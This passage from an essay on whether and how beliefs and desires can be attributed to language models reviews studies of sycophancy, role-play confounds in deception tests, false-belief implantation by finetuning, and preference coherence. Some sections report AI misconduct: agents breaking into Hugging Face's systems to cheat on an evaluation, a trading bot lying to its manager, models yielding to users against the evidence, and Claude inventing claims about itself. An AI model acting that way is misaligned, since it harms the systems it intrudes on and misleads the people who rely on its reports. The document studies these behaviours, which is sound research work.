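(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79,

so it should keep its answer. A model that started at 60% should fall to 39% and change its answer. Some changes after bare disagreement are therefore reasonable, but they should mostly occur on questions where the model was already unsure.

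### Matched contexts

A tester can measure how a piece of text affects a model's answer by running the same conversation with and without that text. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with eleven frontier models. Each test transcript contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. The control transcript was identical except that it left out the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the rate at which the model changed its answer with the pushback minus the rate without it.

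For the belief about amantadine, a tester could make several additions at the same point in the conversation:

| Addition | Example | What a stable belief should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question again | Stay the same, apart from chance |
| Irrelevant material | A page of pasta recipes | Stay the same, apart from chance |
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think that's right" | Change rarely, mainly where the model was unsure |
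| Evidence | A report of severe kidney disease | Change |
| A role | "Answer as a herbalist who distrusts drugs" | Return once the role ends |

The evidence needs its own control, such as the same report altered only to show normal kidney function. If both reports change the answer equally often, the model is reacting to being given a report, not to what the report shows.

The report also shouldn't state the answer, because a model might copy it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated when asked again. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. When given a retrieved sentence instead, the model corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't. This doesn't prove that the model ignores evidence, because a sentence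 without the answer may not be much evidence for a short factual question. A laboratory report that never mentions amantadine is a better test, because the model has to work out what the report implies.

The tester should also either show the model its first answer in every condition or hide it in every condition. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models are more likely to keep an earlier choice when they can see it. When the researchers hid that choice and supplied opposing advice, models changed their answers up to 85% of the time.

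Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has called amantadine safe for 200 patients, and the tester continues each conversation in five ways:

| User's next message | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| The question again | 12 (6%) |
| Pasta recipes and the question | 16 (8%) |
| "I don't think that's right" and the question | 50 (25%) |
| The same disagreement, a normal kidney report and the question | 54 (27%) |
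| The same disagreement, a report of severe kidney disease and the question | 150 (75%) |

Bare disagreement changes 25% of the answers and repeating the question changes 6%, so the disagreement itself accounts for 19 percentage points. With 200 conversations in each condition, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about seven points. The recipes add two points, which could easily be chance. The report of severe disease changes 75% of the answers, compared with 27% for a normal report, so the evidence itself accounts for 48 points. This model gives in to users more than it should, but evidence about the patient's kidneys affects its answers much more.

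Another model might change 6% of its answers when the user repeats the question, 8% when the user disagrees and 12% when the user reports severe disease. It looks steadier, but it would still recommend the drug to most patients whom the drug could harm.

### Answers under pushback

Older experiments often lacked the control needed for the subtraction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a well-known 2023 result in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?" According to Huang and Zhang, that experiment had no matched control, so the figure includes changes that would have happened without the question.

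Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran controlled tests of six small open models on seven sets of questions, with random sampling turned off. When asked to double-check, the models changed 10.3% of their correct answers. Six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully", raised this to 19.7%. Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker named, raised it to 66.5%, and attributing those lines to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

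Most of this effect can't be deference to a person, because the models gave way almost as often (67.7%) when the wrong answer appeared in a corrupted log file. Even when the six unattributed lines repeated the correct answer a model had just given, it switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. Some of these models' apparent yielding may therefore be a general tendency to change answers when text comes between a question and its repetition.

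Repetition can also change a model's answer as if it were new evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models with documents that contradicted their answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents were different and in 76.5% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Several independent documents should count for more than one document restated, so this model was revising its answers partly for bad reasons.

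Ma and colleagues found that four small open models differed widely in how often they gave in to pressure. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 3B gave up 73.6%. Given a reference note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers, but all four did worse when the same note appeared as the user's opinion. Training them to resist pressure often made them resist evidence too. On one set of fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 points and its rate of updating on evidence by about 50 points.

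More capable models generally resist pressure better. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when everyone else in a group disagreed with a model's moral judgement, more capable models gave way in 41.5% of cases and less capable ones in 91.5%. But capable models differ in which kinds of pressure sway them. Huang and Zhang asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, but a tentative challenge that stated no verdict added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Claude Opus 5 was not swayed, even on stories where its own answers had varied. A claim that a model's beliefs are stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what kind of pressure those beliefs withstand.

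Models changed their answers most when they were unsure, as the calculation with Bayes' theorem suggests. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own 21 answers had been fairly evenly divided than on stories where they had all agreed. But even on stories where its answers had been unanimous, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control. That is harder to justify, although 21 matching answers don't prove that the model was certain.

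A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake, and arithmetic questions can show this because they have right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback, and a contrary opinion made it abandon wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually showed no new working, and it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Objections seem to have prompted Sonnet to look for evidence, whereas Haiku mostly treated them as a reason to agree.

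*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports that telling a model to judge disagreement by the evidence reduced bad changes of answer when the opponent just stated a different answer. The instruction helped less when the opponent also gave an argument.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Asking a model to play a role can change its answer without changing its belief, a difficulty that Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda illustrate in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. We can find out what a dog believes by altering its surroundings slightly and watching what it does. With a model, altering the situation means altering the text, and the new text may change the model's belief, start a role-play or give the model a reason to lie, all of which can produce the same answer.

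Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a test prompt that tells the model it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and that nobody else knows about an incident at the facility. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The test would count this reply as dishonest, though the researchers doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. Most of the models they asked judged prompts from this test much less plausible than real ones, and when they told Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now", it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

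They raise the same doubt about an experiment in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha can trade on inside information and then lie to its manager about the trade. If Alpha lies, the model may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be playing a character who is.

In a third example, by contrast, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it was then very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Prompts telling it to pretend to be Qwen, or to be a less plausible character, did not have this effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that the original prompt had really changed what Gemini believed about itself.

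If so, the change needn't count as instability. Whoever writes a model's instructions usually knows which model it is, so "You are Qwen" is evidence, and convincing evidence against it could lead the model to believe again that it is Gemini. But the example shows that a tester can't measure a belief in one conversation and assume the model still holds it in another.

A tester can do the same with the herbalist by ending the role and asking about amantadine again. If the earlier answer returns about as often as it does after the pasta recipes, the role changed only the performance. Since "stop role-playing" is itself an instruction, the tester could also end the role indirectly, for example by asking the model to complete a real order for the patient's medicines.

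### Long conversations and reading

An answer can also shift gradually as text builds up in the context window. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When another model instead tried to persuade GPT-5 using a preset technique, the figure reached 72.7%.

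These shifts are weak evidence of instability, because debates supply arguments, and good arguments are a reason to change one's mind. The reading experiment comes closer to testing irrelevant influence. Models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of what they had read. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing web research on the same topics, so chance variation was probably small, and the reading probably caused most of the 13.5% shift.

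To see whether the models were responding to relevant content, the researchers blacked out the sentences most closely related to each question. In this smaller analysis, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and it still changed 90% when 200 of those sentences were blacked out. But it also changed 90% after reading only those 200 sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of the texts matters more than specific information. However, the rest of a political book still contains arguments for a political outlook, so a cookbook of the same length would be a better control.

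The models also chose actions by selecting software tools, and each choice implied a position. These choices shifted too, though not always by the same amount as the models' stated positions. After debate, for example, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its choices and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0%, though their stated positions shifted by very different amounts. In longer conversations, stated positions moved early and then levelled off, while the choices kept changing. A tester who stops when the answers settle could miss later changes in the model's choices.

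A model's stated confidence can also drift. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B reported less confidence as the user kept talking, even when its answers were no less accurate. So if we attribute 80% confidence to a model, that may be accurate only for the first few turns.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also test stability by giving a model a belief and seeing how well it lasts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as a false report of a recent event, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

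They compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Another, mechanistic editing, directly changed the weights that seemed to store the original fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

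The researchers tested whether a belief generalised by setting tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. If the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they might ask it to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the belief held up when challenged by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also checked whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements it had already learned.

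Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. With prompting, the model used most of the claims in its work but often gave them up when challenged. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that generalised and usually survived challenges, except for the most absurd claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's internal representations of the trained claims mostly resembled those of known truths, though a stricter test could still distinguish all but the most plausible claims.

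These results show why a stability test needs more than repeated questions: a prompted model can apply a claim correctly across many tasks and still drop it at the first serious objection. Keeping the claim can also be a fault. The opposing model in the debates was pointing out real contradictions, so a model that kept the false claim was failing to respond to good arguments. One could reply that 40,000 documents reasonably outweigh four turns of argument. A tester could check this by arguing just as hard against true facts that the model learned in ordinary training, to see whether it defends them as firmly as the false claim.

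Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any text inside a special tag in its prompt as something it knew. They tested it with simple questions about facts not used in training. The original model acted 9% of the time on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag, and after training on 10,000 other facts, it did so 86% of the time. These beliefs held up less well under challenge than ones implanted through the weights. Further training to stop the model from citing the tag raised the scores, but it also rewarded the behaviour the test measured, so the higher scores are weaker evidence of belief.

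A belief that depends on a tag in the conversation disappears when someone deletes the tag. The instance in that conversation may hold the belief firmly even though the model as a whole has no view. Whether the belief is stable therefore depends on whether it is attributed to the instance or to the model.

### The comparison with people

People also change their opinions under pressure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, some volunteers gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing the experimenter's confederates give those answers. We don't conclude that these volunteers had no beliefs about the lines, and we should apply the same standard to models that yield no more often than people do.

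To compare the two, researchers would need to give both the same questions and the same pushback, then subtract how often each changes its answer when simply asked again. They should also look at which answers change. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Asch's design by having models fill a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after seeing other participants' answers. Because a model can answer alone many times, researchers can tell whether the group moved it towards a word it already chose sometimes or one it would hardly ever choose alone. The first kind of shift may only mean that the group's answers resolved a real uncertainty.

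*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) separately measures how often models accept arguments that failed to persuade a person and how often they reject arguments that succeeded, a distinction that a single error rate would hide. But the models were judging whether an argument would change someone else's mind, sometimes while role-playing as that person. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models understand persuasion than of how stable their own beliefs are.

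Even if the rates matched, the causes might differ. A person who says "you're right" to end an argument often keeps acting on the original opinion. A tester can check for this in a model by waiting until it gives in and then asking it to order the medicine. If it orders amantadine after agreeing that the drug is dangerous, the agreement may have been only politeness. People also tend to remember an argument the next day, whereas a model without a memory feature starts its next conversation with no record of it. An attribution about what a model believes at the start of a conversation can therefore be correct even if the model is easily persuaded otherwise by the end.

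### When instability defeats an attribution

For an interpretationist, instability defeats a belief attribution when a rule that doesn't mention the belief predicts the model's behaviour better. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the small models kept their correct answers about 90% of the time when asked to double-check, but only a third of the time after six lines asserting a wrong answer. In the second case, a better prediction would have been that the models would drop any answer the new text contradicted. The attribution is still useful for those models, but only in conversations where nobody has suggested another answer.

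In the invented example, the model kept its answer 75% of the time when someone disagreed without giving a reason. That might be enough for someone predicting how the model will reply to most patients, but not for a hospital whose patients often argue.

A model can also fail to respond to evidence, even if its answers are predictable. If reports of normal kidney function and severe kidney disease changed the model's answer equally often, a tester could still predict that it would call the drug safe. But there would be little reason to say that the model had a belief about this patient, since her condition would make no difference to its answer.

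Sensitivity to irrelevant text would weaken a belief attribution the most. A tester can add "unless the user objects" to an attribution and it will still be useful, because objections are easy to recognise. But if pasta recipes changed the answer as often as a laboratory report did, the tester would have to add "unless the conversation has included recipes", then test football scores, train timetables and everything else a patient might mention before asking about a drug.

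## How to attribute desires and goals

Desires are harder to attribute than beliefs because a single action fits many pairs of belief and desire. Suppose a model accepts a bet that a patient will stop taking amantadine within three months. If p is the probability it gives to this event, it should accept whenever

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss,

where the gain and the loss stand for how much winning and losing matter to the model. A model that puts p at 0.5 will accept if it values the gain just above the loss. A model that puts p at only 0.2 will also accept if it values the gain more than four times as much as the loss, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. The acceptance alone doesn't reveal whether the model expects to win or just badly wants to.

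When Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's degree of belief from its decisions, they avoided this problem by stating in the prompts what each outcome was worth. Someone who wants to find out what a model values can't do that.

The connection between belief and desire may even be part of what the two words mean. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's description of belief and desire as "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent". On his account, to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true.

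### Separating a desire from a belief

A tester can narrow the choice by varying the stakes. Suppose the bet wins or loses points, and a point won matters w times as much to the model as a point lost. As the tester raises the winnings, the model should start accepting when the ratio of possible winnings to possible losses passes

r = (1 − p) / (p × w).

If the model starts accepting at two points won for every point lost, most combinations of p and w are ruled out, but many remain. The tester can then offer the opposite bet, which pays if the patient keeps taking the drug. The model should start accepting that one at a ratio of p / ((1 − p) × w), which differs between combinations that agree about the original bet:

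| Probability of stopping (p) | Weight of a point won (w) | Original bet: accepts above | Opposite bet: accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |

The tester could also ask for the probability in a separate conversation. If the model answers 20% and we trust that figure, w must be 2.

Both methods assume that the model wants only points. Suppose the user clearly expects the patient to stop, and that agreeing with the user is worth half a point to the model. If p is 0.2 and w is 1, a bet that wins two points or loses one has an expected value of −0.4. The half point for agreeing raises this to 0.1, so the model accepts. If the tester multiplies the stakes by ten, the total falls to −3.5 and the model refuses. A model that cared only about points would make the same choice at both stakes.

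*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method that measures a model's beliefs separately in this way and also estimates what the model values. Researchers can then trace a bad decision either to a factual mistake or to a preference that the model's developers didn't want. If a model fails to recommend screening for a patient who turns out to be ill, it may have underestimated the risk or cared too little about missing a case. Better medical information would help only if the model had underestimated the risk.

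### Whether models are disposed to pursue anything

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts: whether models have internal representations of the world, and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They find quite strong evidence for the representations but inconclusive evidence for the dispositions, which they think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires.

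Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard being limited to text as a serious obstacle to having desires, since a person who could act only by writing could still have them. Coding agents, which are models with access to files and software tools, give an interpretationist more behavior to interpret than chatbots do. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when it fails. But a user's prompt sets their goals, and each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current alignment training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, later training and instructions may then give a model conflicting tendencies, with no ranking among them.

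They consider instability the most serious threat. One reply is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own desires, as Goldstein and Lederman's rule for choosing bearers implies. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. To test the second reply, we would have to decide in advance what would please each user. If it is correct, the model's answers should follow the users' wishes, and vary much less when the prompts don't hint at what the user wants to hear.

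How a model learned might also be evidence of what it wants. According to a PhilPeople summary of a chapter by Patrick Butlin, many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which rewards strengthen some behaviours, and similar learning is associated with human and animal desires. But Butlin also worries, according to course slides from Sorbonne Université, that language agents choose their outputs by sampling from a statistical model of human language, which looks nothing like pursuing a goal. The slides describe the remaining disagreement as being about how rich a role a state must play to count as a genuine desire.

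Even if reinforcement produces desires, we can't identify them from the rewards alone. Suppose raters reward a model for accurate, polite answers about drugs. The model might develop a desire to inform patients or a desire to win the raters' approval. Either desire would have earned nearly the same rewards, so we need to see what the model does when approval and accuracy conflict.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

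The best-known test of what models prefer doesn't involve bets. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they would prefer, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

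P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the answers as closely as possible. Here Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability, using the normal distribution. If the gap is 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

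Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this finding depended on forcing the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but answered "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

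This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias against Americans, but it doesn't show that the forced answers were random. Mazeika and colleagues had already allowed for one kind of indifference by averaging over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks option A scores 50–50. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer that all lives are equal whatever it would choose in practice. A better test would keep the neutral option but compare one Japanese life with five American lives. A model that values everyone equally should choose the five. If GPT-4o still answers "no preference", that answer doesn't reflect equal value, and if it chooses the one Japanese life, the bias is real.

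Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 survey questions about values. Trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, report that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, the punctuation or the labels on the options. These results are compatible because a correlation can stay high when every answer shifts by the same amount. A model's ranking may therefore stay the same when a change of format alters how strongly the model seems to hold each opinion, so a tester should have more confidence in the order of a model's preferences than in an exchange rate calculated from them.

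Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preference order stays consistent when an outcome gets better. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, ranked from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model chooses a nature reserve over a new museum half the time, it shouldn't choose a better reserve over the museum less often. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences showed no drop in how often the model chose the outcome as it improved, although models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

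The 59.5% figure is hard to interpret because a sequence fails if the win rate drops by even one answer in 20, while a model whose answers are completely unaffected by the improvements passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average win rates hardly rose from step to step, and only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend. Reasoning had a clearer effect, raising the score of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2% and that of the full-sized model from 41.3% to 58.6%. Scores did not rise consistently with size, since the middle-sized version did better than the full-sized one with or without reasoning. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, but the evidence comes from only one family of models, and the smaller ones may have learned from the larger ones.

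### Whether preferences guide behaviour

All these models only had to state a preference, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on the task they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, most models chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything.

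More capable models were less likely to have cycles in their choices between questions (correlation −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favoured options in one position on the page weakened the correlation only to −0.60. But for choices between professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

A model's choices about which questions to answer affect what it does next, so they are better evidence of desire than a stated ranking. But different combinations of beliefs and desires can still explain the same choice. A model may avoid an awkward question because it dislikes giving bad news, or because it expects to answer badly. The tester could ask the model to predict how well it would answer each question, then compare its choices between questions it predicts it would answer equally well.

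In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first estimated how seven models rank outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

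This result could mean that the models did not want the outcomes, did not believe in the sponsor, or could not do any better. Zhou and Ackerman largely ruled out the last explanation by simply urging the models to try hard, which produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Disbelief is harder to rule out. The models' work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which suggests that they took some promises seriously, but harmful words in a prompt might have had this effect by themselves. The experiment is still strong evidence that we can't infer from a model's coherent ranking that it will try harder to get what it ranks highest.

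Rankings can also fail to predict a model's choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict what they would do in the last round of a game, when they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model valued its own payoff, so testers who want to measure this should observe the model's choices in games.

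A model that acts badly may not be pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates systematic errors from random ones with the formula

error = bias² + variance,

and defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. A model that always recommends 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its error is 400. A model that recommends 80 half the time and 120 the other half has no bias, but its variance is also 400. Only the first model errs in the way we'd expect from something pursuing the wrong goal. In the study's synthetic experiment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger.

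The formula can't identify a goal by itself. The model that always recommends 120 milligrams might want patients to take too much, or it might have misread the guidelines. Random errors don't rule out a stable goal either, because a model may always want the patient to recover but be unsure of the dose.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* (Cheung, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The evaluation's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, instead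 described the break-in as part of a strategy to understand how the evaluation would be graded.

Following the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Cheung defines wanting as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". By this standard the agents clearly wanted something. Cheung adds that a model trained with a reward wants the reward. That doesn't follow, because an agent that wanted to finish every task would have earned much the same reward in training.

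Suppose we say that the agents wanted a high score and wrongly believed that breaking in would help them get one. This explanation summarizes a long record of actions with one goal and one belief. It also implies that the agents would have stopped if they had known that breaking in wouldn't help. The record alone doesn't imply this, and neither does an explanation that mentions only their persistence.

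In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to explaining such events only by what the models were trying to do. He often finds it useful to ask what a model was trying to do, but thinks the design stance is needed to show where the "trying" came from. He argues that companies that ignore their own design decisions shift accountability from themselves to the machine. The impossible tasks and the training for persistence support him, because people chose both. But his argument doesn't show that the agents had no goal, just as an owner's responsibility for a dog's bite doesn't show that the dog didn't want to bite.

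Another objection is that the goal belonged to the people running the evaluation. Goldstein and Levinstein call the desires we attribute to agents "parasitic on explicit instructions". If so, attributing a desire to the agent may only repeat what its user asked for. But the source of a desire doesn't settle who has it, since employees often come to want what their employers want. The instructions also explain only part of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI wanted them to attempt the tasks, but presumably not to break into another company. An agent can get its final goal from its user and still form its own goals about how to reach it.

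Researchers could test these explanations by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and giving the agents different information. They could tell some agents that breaking in can't raise their score, and others that it can but that the evaluators don't want them to break in.

| Explanation | Breaking in can't raise the score | Breaking in raises the score, but the evaluators don't want it |
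|---|---|---|
| The agents want a high score | Stop | Continue |
| The agents want what the evaluators want | Stop | Stop |
| The agents persist with whatever they have started | Continue | Continue |

The researchers would also have to check that the agents believed what they read. An agent that kept trying to break in after reading that this was useless might be persisting out of habit, or it might think the message was part of the test.

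## Whether successful prediction is enough

Suppose a model's answers and choices about amantadine pass every test of consistency and stability. It recommends the drug for patients it rates as low-risk, keeps its recommendation when a user objects without giving a reason, and revises it after reading that a patient has severe kidney disease. We can then attribute to it a belief that the drug is safe for a particular patient, and use this to predict its next answers and choices. Few philosophers would object to using the attribution this way, but they disagree about whether it is also true, and whether its predictive success is what makes it true.

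### Useful fictions and quasi-beliefs

According to fictionalism, attributions of beliefs and desires to language models are false but still worth making. Millière and Buckner describe this as pretending that models have attitudes because it makes conversation with them easier. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) also draws on make-believe.

Fictionalism is most appealing when a model describes itself. When Anthropic had an instance of Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices, Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites this as a reason not to take a model's descriptions of itself at face value. A fictionalist can follow Claude's story, and even predict how it will continue, without believing it.

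A fictional character normally has an author or actor whose own beliefs and intentions explain what the character does. Shevlin asks why our predictions succeed if no mind is behind the chatbot's character. A fictionalist can answer that the training text preserves patterns from many human minds. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The finished story usually makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, better than current assistants, which keep to one character while searching the web and analysing users' pictures.

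The fictionalist's answer does weaken one argument for realism. Fodor argued that everyday psychology predicts people so well that beliefs and desires must be real, and he saw no reason to suppose that it succeeds "by cheating". There is such a reason in the case of a language model, because it was trained to continue text written by people, who have beliefs. Its words could therefore follow the pattern of belief even if it had none.

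Chalmers avoids the dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that amantadine is safe if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Congdon points out that interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In Congdon's example, Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. We can use this quasi-desire to predict such emails, whether or not Claude really desires anything.

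Researchers could restate every result about consistency and stability in terms of quasi-beliefs without changing any numbers, but this would only postpone the question of whether successful prediction is enough for belief. If a model tells a patient something it quasi-believes to be false, we still have to decide whether it lied to her.

### Belief without further conditions

Interpretationists call these states beliefs, without the prefix. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also attribute beliefs to models without looking inside them, but they start from ordinary observation instead of a theory of belief. They argue that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, we observe that it understands the question and answers it. We are reliable at recognising such acts in people, so we have good initial reason to trust ourselves here. But answering a question, as opposed to emitting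 suitable words, requires beliefs and intentions. So anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answered is also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it.

A sceptic will say that we observe only suitable words on a screen, and that calling this "answering" already assumes a mind. Cappelen and Dever think many such doubts rest on a fallacy. They argue that even though ChatGPT is autocomplete, it doesn't follow that it is just autocomplete, any more than it follows that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is one. A more careful sceptic might say that autocompletion fully explains what ChatGPT does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "what ChatGPT does" includes understanding questions, the explanation no longer supports scepticism, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

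That reply is too quick, because the sceptic doesn't have to assume that ChatGPT understands nothing. They need only claim that once we can explain its words, we have no evidence left that it understands anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer this version better in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that a mechanical explanation makes beliefs superfluous only if it competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two. An account of someone's neurons doesn't normally compete with an account of their reasons. Training on next-word prediction doesn't rule out reasoning either, since predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is …" is a logic problem.

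Grzankowski and colleagues admit that the mechanical explanation is simpler, because it doesn't posit any beliefs. But "it multiplies matrices" would fit any output, so a doctor can't use it to predict whether the model will recommend amantadine. They accept that such explanations give more reason to doubt a model's reports of conscious experience than to doubt that it has beliefs. A model trained on human descriptions of pain would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

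### Dispositions and degrees

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel identifies belief with dispositions and argues that the mechanism producing those dispositions doesn't matter. On his view, an alien disposed to call plaid dungarees hideous, refuse to wear them and feel revolted at the sight of them would believe that they are hideous, however different its internal workings were from ours.

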